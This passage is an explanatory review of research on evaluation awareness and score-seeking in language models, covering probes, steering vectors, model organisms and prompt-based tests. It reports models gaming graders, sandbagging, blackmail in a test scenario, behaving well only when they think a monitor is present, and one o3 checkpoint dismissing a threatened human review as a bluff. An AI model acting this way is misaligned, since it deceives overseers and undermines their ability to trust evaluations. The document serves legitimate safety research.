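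The objection also applies to studies that use natural prompts only to check a probe. If a probe distinguishes benchmark prompts from chats well, format could explain some or all of its success. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used a method like Nguyen and colleagues' on models of many sizes and, according to Devbunova, found that the probe signal grew with model size. This may be because larger models recognise tests better, or because they represent the format of a prompt more clearly.

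One could reply that the labels in the 2×2 study record where a prompt came from, which may differ from what the model took it to be. A model might reasonably mistake a user's question for an exam question if it has been rewritten with four lettered options. A probe that detects the model's belief should then classify the prompt as an evaluation. Similarly, the opening line of a casual dialogue contains little to suggest a test. The standard probe's errors therefore don't prove that it fails to detect whether the model recognizes a test. But they do mean that its high accuracy on benchmarks and chats is weak evidence that it succeeds, because it could have reached that accuracy by detecting layout alone.

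Devbunova takes the second probe's results as a sign that training can separate context from format. But the probe's training and test prompts came from the same four collections, so it could have learned to recognise the dialogue benchmark and the style of the rewriting model. It also classed every prompt from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as deployment, as would be expected if it had learned to recognise particular datasets rather than testing in general. The study covers only one fairly small model.

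If a probe detects more than a prompt's format, its score must change when the evidence of a test changes but the format does not, and stay the same when only the format changes. This must hold for kinds of prompt that were not in the probe's training data. Even then, the probe might detect cues that the model encodes but doesn't treat as evidence of a test. The evidence would be stronger if the score predicted, prompt by prompt, something the model does only when it recognises a test.

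### Newer probes

Heidari and colleagues partly answer the objection. Their training pairs match in style, length and topic, so the direction is unlikely to reflect mainly format. In all six open-weight models they studied, the best layer separated an honesty benchmark from real chats with an AUC above 0.7. But the benchmark prompts and chats differed in topic, style and length, as the researchers acknowledge. A prompt's probe score was also only weakly correlated with written evaluation awareness. The correlation stayed below 0.19 across all models and layers, and for four of the six models it was no higher than a random direction could produce.

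Their results suggest that an internal distinction between tests and chats appears early in training. In the Olmo 3 models, which have public checkpoints from several training stages, the distinction was present even before fine-tuning. How often a model writes that it is being tested depends more on later training. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* that the largest Olmo 3 model wrote about being tested at similar rates after each of two fine-tuning stages, but much more often after reinforcement learning. This resembles the rise during o3's training.

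Donnelly and colleagues devised a more direct check using a model organism, a model deliberately given a known trait. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most of the model's written reasoning about evaluation but kept the symbol. The researchers could then test whether a probe built on the original model predicted when the new one would produce §.

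The system prompt, as well as format, affected how often the symbol appeared. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers by default and 94.3% when the researchers stated in the system prompt that the interaction was an evaluation. When they stated that it was not, the rate was below 1% on every dataset where they tried this.

The probe built from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs failed to predict the symbol on three of four datasets, with AUCs of 0.443 to 0.494. It reached 0.931 on the fourth, but that result is open to Devbunova's objection, because the prompt's opening word, "Answer" or "Make", alone predicted the symbol there with an AUC of 0.973. The best probe, trained on passages in which the original model wrote about tests, had a median AUC of 0.661. A method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.717, and a copy of the model trained to answer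 questions about activations reached 0.632.

These results don't rule out better probes. The organism mostly recognises exam-style questions. It produced § on 99.7% of items from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but rarely on harmful requests, even though some of those requests had led the original model to write about being tested. Training may also have changed how the organism represents tests, which would put probes built on the original model at a disadvantage.

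### Making a test-aware model act as if deployed

Hua and colleagues tested steering on a model organism that, as Donnelly and colleagues describe it, writes Python type hints (optional labels for the kinds of data in a program) during evaluations but not in deployment. It also treats any interaction with a fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. The researchers therefore knew how the model should behave if it believed it was in deployment. Steering it towards deployment made it write fewer type hints, and Feng and colleagues add that this happened even when the prompt still contained a cue to evaluation.

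The organism is useful because testers know how it behaves in deployment, which they don't know for an ordinary model. It also makes steering easier, because training gave the model a simple rule linking evaluation to type hints, so weakening its idea of evaluation should weaken the habit of adding them.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the direction from the same 16 pairs on their own model organism. Steering the model towards evaluation raised the rate of § on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering it towards deployment lowered the rate to 0.2%. On MMLU exam questions, steering towards deployment lowered the rate only from 99.7% to 90.6%, whereas a system prompt denying that the model was being evaluated lowered it to 0.1%. Such a denial might have less effect on a model that does not treat its prompt as reliable.

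The same direction could change how often the symbol appeared, yet it was almost useless for predicting when the symbol would appear. Heidari and colleagues found a similar mismatch: their probe scores barely tracked written awareness, but steering towards evaluation raised the average awareness rating by up to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale in Qwen3-8B. Successful steering doesn't validate the matching probe, because pushing activations along a direction can affect what a model writes even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to represent a test.

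### Different models, different effects

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) used steering to study how test awareness affects compliance with harmful requests. They wrote 2,587 pairs of requests, in which one version named a plausible website or organisation and the other named an obviously fictitious one. A judge model picked out passages in the models' reasoning that showed awareness of a test and passages that did not.

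For each passage T, they averaged the activations h over its tokens, T̃ = (1/|T|) Σₜ hₜ, and trained a classifier, P(aware | T̃) = softmax(M T̃). M has one row per class, and softmax turns the two resulting scores into probabilities. The best probes classified 92.7 to 95.4% of new passages correctly. This task is easier than detecting when a model recognizes a test without writing so, because the passages often contain words such as "testing".

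The researchers steered the model by changing its parameters instead of adding a vector at each step. They found the 800 rows of weights most closely aligned with the classifier's "aware" direction, m, and changed each row w to w + αm. In QwQ-32B, a positive α raised the share of answers showing written evaluation awareness on the paired requests from 17.7% to 57.9%, and a negative α lowered it to 0.81%.

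The effect on behaviour was much less consistent. In a separate set of 150 paired tasks, the models had to use a tool to do something harmful, such as forging a transcript from a real or an invented university. The table shows how often each model carried out the tasks.

| Model | Institution | No steering | Towards unaware | Towards aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
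| QwQ-32B | Invented | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12.0% | 9.39% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Invented | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

More awareness made QwQ and the DeepSeek model more willing to do harm, perhaps because an act in a test has no real consequences. For Qwen3, less awareness roughly doubled compliance, so recognising a test may have made it less willing to comply. But more awareness also raised Qwen3's compliance slightly, so awareness didn't simply make it more cautious. Testers therefore can't apply one correction to every model. The shifts were also specific to this set of tasks. On HarmBench and the original paired requests, Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change in compliance, as rated by the judge model.

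### What else a steering vector changes

If a model refuses fewer harmful requests when a vector steers it towards deployment, this may be because it no longer thinks it is being tested, or because the vector weakened refusal directly. Feng and colleagues tried to separate these effects in QwQ-32B by working with neurons, the individual units within a layer. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how active the neuron is.

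The researchers selected the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other reasoning, and held each one at its average level in the other reasoning. This cut the rate of written remarks about being tested from between 12.6% and 51.8% to 1.4% or less in every main experiment, including those on other models. QwQ also refused less often, even in responses that had never mentioned a test. The loss of the written remarks explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals.

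They then repeated the intervention without its component along a direction associated with refusal. If Δ is the change the intervention makes to a layer's output and r̂ is the unit vector in that direction, the corrected change is Δ′ = Δ − (Δ · r̂) r̂. This restored about half the lost refusals while written awareness stayed low. About half of the original drop in refusals therefore came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. The other half could reflect a change in evaluation awareness or other functions of the same neurons.

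Feng and colleagues also used a probe to check for awareness of being tested that the model hadn't written down. The probe's score fell when they fixed the selected neurons, even before the model had begun to reason. On those prompts, fixing 30,000 selected neurons lowered the score by 1.98, while fixing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 1.07. More than half the drop could therefore come from disturbing that many neurons, regardless of which ones. They also found that suppressing awareness made QwQ refuse less, which seems to conflict with Abdelnabi and Salem's result for the same model, though the tasks and intervention methods differed.

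Vectors unrelated to evaluation can have large effects too. UK AISI repeated Anthropic's steering method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. An AI-generated news summary by Smith, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, describes a control vector built from two sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf. It changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector contrasting evaluation with deployment. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to no blackmail and frequent remarks about being evaluated.

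According to the summary, the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real effects of evaluation awareness. But a steering result needs a comparison with several unrelated vectors of similar strength, because a single control could happen to have a large effect or almost none. Choosing controls is also difficult, because one that still points partly towards the target would make a specific effect look like a general one. *SteerCheck* (2026) measures how much of the target direction remains in controls made by randomising signs in the construction of the original vector.

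### Mixed results on o3

Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI steered the released o3 and the late checkpoint from its capabilities training, using the pairs from Hua and colleagues and several other sets. If these models misbehaved less because they recognised evaluations, steering towards evaluation should have reduced misaligned actions and steering towards deployment should have increased them. Instead, the effects on written awareness and misaligned actions were mixed. The same kind of steering made actions more aligned in some tests and less aligned in others, and in some cases steering in either direction removed misaligned actions.

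They conclude that the distinction between evaluation and deployment is not the right concept, at least for this model. In another experiment that supports this, they ran two versions of Sandbagging QA, both of which told the model it was being evaluated. One version said that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and the other said that scoring below it would. Reasoning that could count as evaluation awareness increased during training only in the first version, where the model had an incentive to underperform. Both prompts disclosed the evaluation, so the difference can't be explained by the model recognising it, but could be explained by what the model stood to gain or lose from its score.

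The steering results alone are weaker evidence for that conclusion. Strong steering in any direction might disrupt the reasoning behind a misaligned action, which would also explain why opposite vectors sometimes had the same effect. Testing unrelated control vectors would help distinguish this disruption from a poor choice of concept. The GLM-5 team also tried vectors meant to change what the model thinks an evaluation is testing for. According to Smith's summary, in preliminary results these worked at least as well as vectors meant to hide the evaluation.

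## Why recognising the test distorts a test of score-seeking in particular

A model's guess about what its testers are looking for can affect many kinds of safety test, but it matters most in tests for score-seeking, because score-seeking itself gives a model a reason to hide the trait. A score-seeker can often protect its score by giving the answer an honest model would give. By contrast, a model that is bad at arithmetic can't pass an arithmetic test by recognising it, and a model that tends to give long answers has no reason to shorten them just because someone is measuring their length.

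### An answer key with a mistake in it

Suppose a model takes a geography quiz that a script scores against an answer key. Its instructions are to answer correctly. The model reads the key, which lists Sydney as the capital of Australia, although the model has learned that the capital is Canberra. An intent-aligned model answers Canberra and loses the mark, while a score-seeker answers Sydney. Testers who planted the mistake could apparently tell from the answer which kind of model they have.

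If the score-seeker suspects that the mistake is there to test its honesty, it has two possible graders to consider, the script with the wrong key and the people who will read the result. If it expects the people's verdict to count, it answers Canberra because the true answer earns the better score, and the testers record an honest model. This is a false negative. The model is still seeking a high score, but the test misses this because the model has changed its belief about who the grader is and what the grader rewards.

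A score-seeker that recognises the test produces a false negative only if it also guesses correctly what the testers want. If it guesses wrongly, it could answer Sydney and get caught. Testers can't rely on such mistakes, since Højmark and colleagues note that further training typically reduces them.

The motive to hide also depends on which scores the model values. A model has something to gain from impressing the testers if it values an evaluator's approval for its own sake, or if it expects a bad result to lead to retraining, which it wants to avoid. It gains nothing if it values only the reward it gets during training and is sure that nobody will train it on this test.

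The opposite error is a false positive, in which a model with no interest in its score answers Sydney, just as a score-seeker would. It might read the key as an instruction, for example if it thinks the user is checking the scoring script and wants answers that match. It might treat the quiz as a puzzle whose intended solution is to find and use the key. On a harder question, it might believe the key over its own memory.

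Højmark and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in preliminary experiments and call it belief transfer. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it further on invented documents in which EU law preferred a particular way of building lists in Python. The model adopted that style because it concluded that OpenAI's leadership must endorse EU law. Models like this one changed their behaviour by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers could not tell whom a model was trying to please. A helpful model might similarly infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, and follow the grader for the users' sake.

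### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with people. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, drew attention to demand characteristics, cues that let participants work out what the researchers expect to find. Orne (1979) looks back on that paper in *This Week's Citation Classic* and describes experimental subjects as active participants whose view of the whole situation may strongly affect their behaviour.

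The review *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* reports that Orne was struck by how helpful participants were. They believed science was important and tried to be a "good subject" by responding more to what they thought the researchers wanted than to the explicit instructions. Similarly, a score-seeker that recognises the quiz chooses its answer by guessing what the testers hope to see, even though it was told to answer correctly.

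In people, cues to what researchers expect usually have a small effect. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effect sizes from 52 studies that varied explicit cues of this kind. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), but the effects differed between studies. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* found no evidence that revealing the hypothesis to experienced online participants changed their behaviour. It adds that earlier work had found consistent effects only in small groups of students tested in person, and when the cues were especially obvious.

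Despite these findings, the effect on a score-seeker could still be large. To change a result, a participant has to guess the hypothesis and want to act on the guess. Someone filling in an online survey may know the hypothesis and not care about it, whereas a score-seeker cares by definition. An average over many models could therefore show almost no effect of recognition even if the few score-seekers among them changed their answers completely.

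### How training can reward the guess

Before reinforcement learning begins, a model has already read about graders, reward models and alignment tests in its training text. This knowledge alone does not give it a desire for a high score. But people take part in few experiments, while a model in training attempts a huge number of scored tasks, and on some attempts it will happen to reason about what the scorer checks. This repetition could turn knowledge about tests into a habit of guessing what they measure.

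If the scorer differs from the intended task, for example by favouring answers that sound confident, reasoning about what is being tested tends to earn more reward, so training makes that reasoning more likely. If the scorer matches the task exactly, the reasoning earns no extra reward, but it need not reduce the reward either. Over many tasks, the model could therefore learn to reason about what is being tested, even though its developers never meant to teach this.

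OpenAI similarly suggests that metagaming may be so widely useful for earning reward that heavy reinforcement learning tends to produce it in capable models. The rise during o3's training fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. OpenAI also says the pressure could continue after release. When monitors catch a deployed model misbehaving, developers turn those cases into tests and improve the model's scores on them, which could favour a model that misbehaves only when it correctly expects nobody to notice.

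It is less clear whether a habit of guessing amounts to valuing the score. A habit that depends on cues in the prompt should fade without them, while a model that values the score should keep looking for a grader. The alignment tests on o3 were full of such cues, so they can't settle the question. Either way, the habit would help a model notice that a wrong answer key might be a test.

Evaluation awareness could also weaken attempts to train score-seeking away, because the model may change only its guess about what earns the reward, as o3 may have done in Log Falsification. Højmark and colleagues see preliminary support for this in the anti-scheming study by Apollo and OpenAI, where alignment training carried over significantly less well to new situations when the model had been more aware of its graders during training.

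### How much a clean result is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much recognition can weaken a test. Suppose testers start with a 30% belief that a model is a score-seeker. A result is clean if the model gives the true answer. A non-seeker gives a clean result with probability 0.95, whether or not it recognises the test. A score-seeker gives one with probability 0.2 if it doesn't recognise the test and 0.95 if it does. Both kinds of model are equally likely to recognise the test, and the testers can't tell whether a model has recognised it.

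If r is the probability of recognition, a score-seeker gives a clean result with probability

q = 0.2(1 − r) + 0.95r

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model with a clean result is a score-seeker is

0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7 × 0.95)

With no recognition, q is 0.2 and the result is 0.06 / 0.725, or about 8%. The table gives the results for other recognition rates, and the probability that a model is a score-seeker if it gives the keyed answer.

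| Recognition | Clean results from score-seekers | Probability of a score-seeker after a clean result | Probability of a score-seeker after the keyed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 8% | 87% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 21% | 78% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 28% | 52% |
| 100% | 95% | 30% | 30% |

At 90% recognition, a clean result lowers the testers' estimated probability of score-seeking only from 30% to 28%. The keyed answer also becomes weaker evidence, because so few score-seekers give it that nearly half of the keyed answers come from non-seekers that misread the situation.

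The formula should use the rate at which score-seekers recognise the test, because in this example recognition doesn't change how non-seekers behave. Suppose score-seekers recognise it 90% of the time and non-seekers only 10%. The average rate across all models is then 34%, and testers who put that figure into the formula would calculate a 17% chance that a model with a clean result is a score-seeker. The correct figure is still 28%. Score-seekers plausibly do recognise the test more often, because a model that studies how its work is scored is more likely to notice something odd about the key.

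Testers could correct for recognition if they could detect it reliably, but written remarks miss some of it and current probes are not accurate enough to detect the rest. With reliable detection and equal recognition rates, testers could discard the runs in which the model recognised the test, which would return the estimate to 8%. If score-seekers recognised the test 90% of the time and other models 10%, recognition would be evidence of score-seeking. A clean result with recognition would then raise the estimate to 79%, and a clean result without it would lower the estimate to 1%.

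Repeating the test helps only if recognition varies between runs. Suppose a score-seeker has a 50% chance of recognising the test on each run, independently of the others. Ten clean results would then lower the estimated probability that the model is a score-seeker to about 0.3%. If instead half of all score-seekers recognise the test every time and the other half never do, ten clean results would leave the estimate at 18%, and a thousand would not lower it further. Real models probably fall between these cases, since the same prompt gives them the same clues on every run.

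### Why removing the awareness is no cure

Testers could try to prevent recognition by making the quiz more realistic or by steering the model towards deployment. If this worked and changed nothing else, a clean result would lower the estimate to 8%. But a score-seeker answers Sydney only because it believes its answer will be scored, and it loses that reason if the change also convinces it that its answer won't be.

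| What the model believes | Score-seeker's answer | Intent-aligned model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Its score depends on the key | Sydney | Canberra |
| Its score depends on honesty | Canberra | Canberra |
| Nobody will score its answer | Probably Canberra | Canberra |

The quiz separates a score-seeker from a non-seeker only when the model believes that its score depends on the key. If the model believes that nobody is scoring it, a score-seeker may be as likely as a non-seeker to produce a clean result. The probability that the model is a score-seeker would then still be 30%, but testers who measured recognition perfectly and found none could report 8%.

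Steering carries this risk because belief in a test and belief in a grader are closely related. A vector built from Hua and colleagues' pairs of user and evaluator prompts, for example, may weaken both. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic result suggesting that belief in a grader affects behaviour. Steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of a grader changed what it did and lowered its reward in training. If a steered model stops following the key, it may have lost the belief that made its score-seeking visible but kept the underlying tendency.

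A good test therefore lets the model keep believing that something scores its work but hides which choice the testers are examining. Psychologists do much the same when they tell people they are in an experiment but give them a cover story about its purpose. Better versions of the quiz try to ensure that the model knows about the script and the key but thinks the wrong entry is an ordinary mistake.

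Testing for score-seeking is difficult because the test needs a conflict between the grader and someone else. Højmark and colleagues point out that an explicit conflict makes the test informative but may also reveal to the model that it is being tested. Some models have noticed the conflict and sided against the stated grader.

### Behaving well because a grader is watching

Under the broad definition that Højmark and colleagues use, a model that correctly answers Canberra only because it thinks the testers are scoring honesty is still a score-seeker. Its motive matters because it may answer correctly only when it believes someone is watching. OpenAI warns that such a model would behave well in deployment only where it believes a monitor is present. For example, a model working where privacy rules limit data storage might conclude that its actions are less likely to be logged.

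Models also seem to write about graders much less often in ordinary use than in tests. OpenAI flagged samples of its traffic, confirmed the results by hand, and found metagaming in about 0.01% of internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in public use. These counts exclude anything the models didn't write down. Still, if a model's good behaviour in a test depends on thinking about a grader, it may behave differently in ordinary use, where it seldom thinks about one.

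Even an intent-aligned model might behave differently when it recognises a test if it thinks the test is harmless. It might answer Sydney to help its developers check the script, or attack a simulated computer because no real person depends on it, just as a pilot who is careful with passengers might deliberately crash a flight simulator. Testers who look for score-seeking by comparing a model's behaviour when it recognises a test with its behaviour when it doesn't could mistake such a model for a score-seeker.

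Whether a model behaves better or worse when it recognises a test is an unreliable sign of score-seeking. A score-seeker would usually behave better, and a model that thinks the test is harmless might behave worse. But a score-seeker may guess wrongly what earns the score, and an intent-aligned model may take extra care when it thinks its developers are relying on the result. Changing what the model thinks the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues do, is more informative, as long as the model still knows that the user wants the true answer.

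## Tests that state the scoring rule in the prompt

The most direct way to test whether a model sides with a grader over a user is to state what each wants in the same prompt. These tests are easy to run because they require no further training, and they have produced some of the clearest examples of models siding with a grader. But stating the conflict openly can also lead the model to recognize that it is being tested.

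### The odd-or-even test

In the simplest version, the late o3 checkpoint was asked for an odd number but answered 4 because stray metadata showed a grader rewarding even numbers. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes many variations on this task. In these variations, the hint favours odd numbers, and the researchers call the share of odd answers the gaming rate.

The researchers wanted a task that raised no question of whether the scenario was real, so they asked the model for a number, with no story attached. They could even tell the model that it was in a test for reward hacking. In more elaborate tests, the model often recognised the test, reasoned about it at length and then chose the misaligned action anyway, so recognition alone didn't explain its choices.

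The model's use of the hint depended on what the field's label meant. It didn't follow the hint when the field was called "cost", "loss" or "evaluation", but as training went on it increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade". This is evidence against the innocent explanation that the model followed the hint only because a field about rewards stands out in a very short prompt and looks like something it is supposed to use. The result for "evaluation" also suggests that mentioning testing isn't enough to produce the behaviour. Renaming the field can't show whether the model thought the user wanted it to use the hint, because a model solving a puzzle would also seek a high score and avoid a high cost.

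Paraphrasing the instructions changed the gaming rate a good deal, so a rate from any one wording means little by itself. Across wordings, though, the late checkpoint consistently followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3.

The researchers also obscured the hint by writing it in brainfuck, a notoriously unreadable programming language. The late checkpoint decoded it entirely in its reasoning and then followed it. This counts against the idea that the model follows such hints only because they are the easiest thing in the prompt to act on. But a coded message makes the task look even more like a puzzle, so this result is weak evidence of what the model thought the user wanted.

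In another set of variations, the researchers told the model that following the hint would be misaligned, and then, with growing emphasis, that they did not want it to do so. A model that had only misunderstood the request should have stopped, but by the end of the capabilities training, this one still followed the hint in some runs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reward hacking more generally. Telling models not to exploit particular features of their environment reduced reward hacking substantially but did not eliminate it.

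Finally, the researchers tried threats, starting with a line saying that a certain percentage of responses would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. The late checkpoint was somewhat sensitive to the percentage, but it sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain. They then told it that a human would review its reasoning whenever it violated the instructions, and the gaming rate still did not fall to zero. In its reasoning, the model often convinced itself that the threat was a bluff. In one transcript, it concluded that "they purposely mention to scare but there is no actual human review".

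The bluff shows a weakness in all of these variations. Each one adds a claim to the prompt that the model may not believe. The researchers warn that they couldn't, for example, tell the model that odd numbers lead to shutdown and assume it would act as if this were true. They say the model repeatedly considered almost every plausible reading of the prompt. The gaming rate therefore measures how strongly a model leans towards one reading of an ambiguous situation, and is most useful for comparing checkpoints on the same prompt.

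### What changed during and after o3's training

The rise from the early to the late checkpoint is what we would expect if capabilities training had made o3 more of a score-seeker. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found a similar trend in four pairs of open-source models, where reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of reward hacking by between 32% and 170%. This supports the score-seeking explanation only indirectly, because a model can reward hack without internally representing a grader.

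The lower rate in the released o3 is harder to interpret, because the safety training before its release could have either weakened the model's interest in the reward or taught it to recognise this kind of trap. In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one reader favours the first explanation because OpenAI probably didn't train o3 on tasks like this one. A model that had only learned to spot particular traps would have been unlikely to improve here.

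Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote OpenAI's study of metagaming, thinks the released o3 improved partly because it recognises the test. When it declines the hint, it writes explicitly and at length about being in an alignment test, and he would bet that its choice depends heavily on this. Nobody had yet checked by editing the reasoning in this task, though the editing experiments described earlier showed that o3's behaviour depended on such passages in other scenarios. Schoen also points out that the released o3 still hacks rewards in ordinary use, so the safety training can't have removed the tendency completely.

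The two views are compatible. Safety training could have both reduced o3's interest in the reward and taught it to behave better when it notices a trap, and we can't tell from the gaming rate how much each contributed. The improvement also may not last. OpenAI saw reasoning about the reward process increase again when it gave safety-trained models more capabilities training, although it has not studied this in depth.

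### The same test with the incentive reversed

The odd-or-even test varies what the grader rewards, while the two versions of Sandbagging QA vary what happens to the model because of its score. As o3's capabilities training went on, the model talked about evaluation more in the default version, where a high score blocks deployment, but not in the reversed version, where a low score blocks it. OpenAI used many definitions of evaluation awareness, so the result does not depend on any single one.

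This suggests that a model's evaluation awareness varies with the test it is given. If o3 had become better at noticing tests, or more inclined to mention them, talk of evaluation should have increased in both versions. OpenAI also found that the model's ability to tell test transcripts from real ones, when asked, did not improve significantly over the same period. The change seems to have been in how readily the model thought about evaluation, and this depended on the incentives.

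The likely reason is that a model that wants both to answer well and to be deployed has to choose between them only in the default version. In the reversed version, answering well also leads to deployment. The consequences for its deployment or capabilities also seem to be at least part of why the released o3 sometimes underperformed in the default version, and it continued to do so when researchers varied the set-up in many ways.

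Testers of score-seeking might find that a model mentions evaluation in 2% of ordinary coding tasks, then assume the same rate when they add a conflict between the grader and the user. But the conflict itself may make the model think about evaluation more, so the 2% would be too low. Comparing a prompt that contains a conflict with one that doesn't has the same problem, because the prompts may differ in evaluation awareness as well as in what the grader rewards. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping the conflict in both prompts and swapping what the grader rewards with what the user asks for.

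The experiment counted only what the model wrote, so o3 might have been equally aware of the evaluation in both versions and had less reason to discuss it in one. It also covered only one test and one training run.

### Swapping preferences in a coding task

Højmark and colleagues used the swapping method in tests that gave models short Python problems. Each prompt included a note that the grader prefers one coding style and another party, either users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The styles were neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so the note gave the only principled reason to choose one over the other.

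The researchers then swapped the two preferences and measured the difference in behaviour. For example, if a model used double quotes in 75% of its answers when the grader wanted them and 25% when users wanted them, the gap would be +50 percentage points. A positive gap means the model followed the grader, and a negative one means it followed the other party. Because the two prompts are otherwise alike, any general tendency to use double quotes cancels out.

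The models often ignored the note and just solved the problem. To get a usable result, Højmark and colleagues had to add an instruction to reason explicitly about each party's preferences. This may have made the prompt easier to recognise as a test, since an ordinary request for a Python function does not ask the model to consider different parties' preferences about quotation marks.

The researchers checked the method by telling models to put the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership above everything else. The test correctly identified the favoured party each time. This shows that the test works when a model openly pursues someone's approval. These models had no reason to hide their preference, so the result doesn't show that the test would detect a model that did.

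Without such instructions, both o3 checkpoints sided with the grader against users and against the leadership in every condition. GPT-5.5's result depended on which message contained the note. OpenAI's prompt format separates system, developer and user messages, and OpenAI trains its models to give user messages the least authority. GPT-5.5 clearly followed the grader when the note was in the developer message, but the average effect was weak when it was in the user message.

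That weak average combined two opposite results. In half of the runs, the researchers put a short prefix describing the task as a "subtle bug" before the user's message, to make the model think about what the task was really testing. The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for notes in the user's message.

| Model | Grader's opponent | Gap without the prefix | Gap with the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
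| Early o3 checkpoint | Users | +50 | +63 |
| Early o3 checkpoint | OpenAI's leadership | +45 | +56 |
| Late o3 checkpoint | Users | +66 | +73 |
| Late o3 checkpoint | OpenAI's leadership | +45 | +50 |
| GPT-5.5 | Users | +40 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's leadership | +19 | −9 |

The one-line prefix made the o3 checkpoints follow the grader more. GPT-5.5 looked like a score-seeker without the prefix, but seemed to mildly prefer anyone other than the grader once it was added. GPT-5.5 had been through safety training and the o3 checkpoints had not, which may explain part of the difference.

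### Why the tests can't rank the checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind can sometimes detect score-seeking but can't measure how strong it is. They expected the late checkpoint to be more of a score-seeker than the early one. In the table, the late checkpoint has a larger gap against users, but its gap against the leadership is the same or smaller. When the note was in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint had larger gaps against both users and the leadership. Five other prompt-based tests, including an odd-or-even test, gave mixed results. The early checkpoint followed the grader more on two, the late checkpoint did on two, and they tied on the fifth. The rise in the odd-or-even gaming rate therefore isn't enough to show that score-seeking increased in general.

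Their preferred explanation is that the late checkpoint metagames more. It reasons at length about what the test might be for, which weakens the connection between the stated preference and its answer. The late checkpoint also scores lower on IFEval, a standard benchmark of general instruction following that doesn't involve graders. A model that responds less to anything in its prompt will have smaller gaps even if it wants a high score just as much.

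The prompt tests may also be right, and the late checkpoint may not have been more of a score-seeker. Højmark and colleagues consider this less likely, partly because pursuing the grader's approval is useful in almost any training environment and partly because contrastive SDF, which changes the model's beliefs by further training, showed an increase in score-seeking. But they acknowledge that the prompt results fit both explanations and are weak evidence for one over the other. The case against the prompt tests therefore depends heavily on how much one trusts contrastive SDF.

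The same paper gives overall rates for a group of tests designed to draw out score-seeking, including the odd-or-even test, coding tasks with a grading script hidden among the files, and tasks with documents describing the conflicting wishes of users, graders and leadership. The two o3 checkpoints wrote about satisfying a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The second rate is higher because it includes actions that clearly favoured the grader even when the model didn't say so.

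These rates show that both checkpoints often took the grader into account. However, another model, GPT-5.4-mini, labelled the transcripts, and Højmark and colleagues describe its labels as noisy. The label for actions can also include false positives. In a task with only two possible answers, a model that treats the grader's stated preference as an instruction will give the same answer as a model that values its score.

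One result was in the expected direction, however. When the checkpoints had access to a command line, they looked for grading scripts, rubrics or answer keys in roughly a quarter to a third of the samples on these tests, and the late checkpoint did so more often. The count includes cases in which a model came across a script during normal work and read it, so a search doesn't always indicate an intention to cheat.

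### Transcripts of models gaming the tests

Some transcripts show how recognising the test can produce the answer that testers hope for. Højmark and colleagues picked out three examples by hand:

- A model chose users over the grader and explained that graders would reward this choice.
- Another model decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership.
- GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test, and wrote its code in the user's preferred style.

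Only the first model stated a motive that clearly makes it a score-seeker, and judging it by its answer alone would have given a false negative. The other two may have had the same motive, or they may have recognised the test and also cared more about the leadership or the user. When a model calls something a trap, this shows that it has noticed the test, but not why it avoids the trap.

Another transcript from the late o3 checkpoint is even less clear. The model worked out that it needed double quotes to get a good score. It then wondered whether the test was about putting obedience to a higher authority ahead of its grade, and considered that "maybe we should purposely align with OpenAI leadership even if it reduces grade". It used single quotes. The model may still have been seeking a score, if it supposed that the real test rewarded obedience to the leadership, or it may have been willing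 to accept a lower grade.

Such clear cases are rare. Højmark and colleagues counted transcripts in which a model both wrote that the conflict was a test and went against the stated grader. The rate was very low for the o3 checkpoints. It was much higher for GPT-5.5, but only when the note was in the user's message. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.5 may treat a claim about graders as less credible from a user than from a developer, and so more readily identify it as part of a test.

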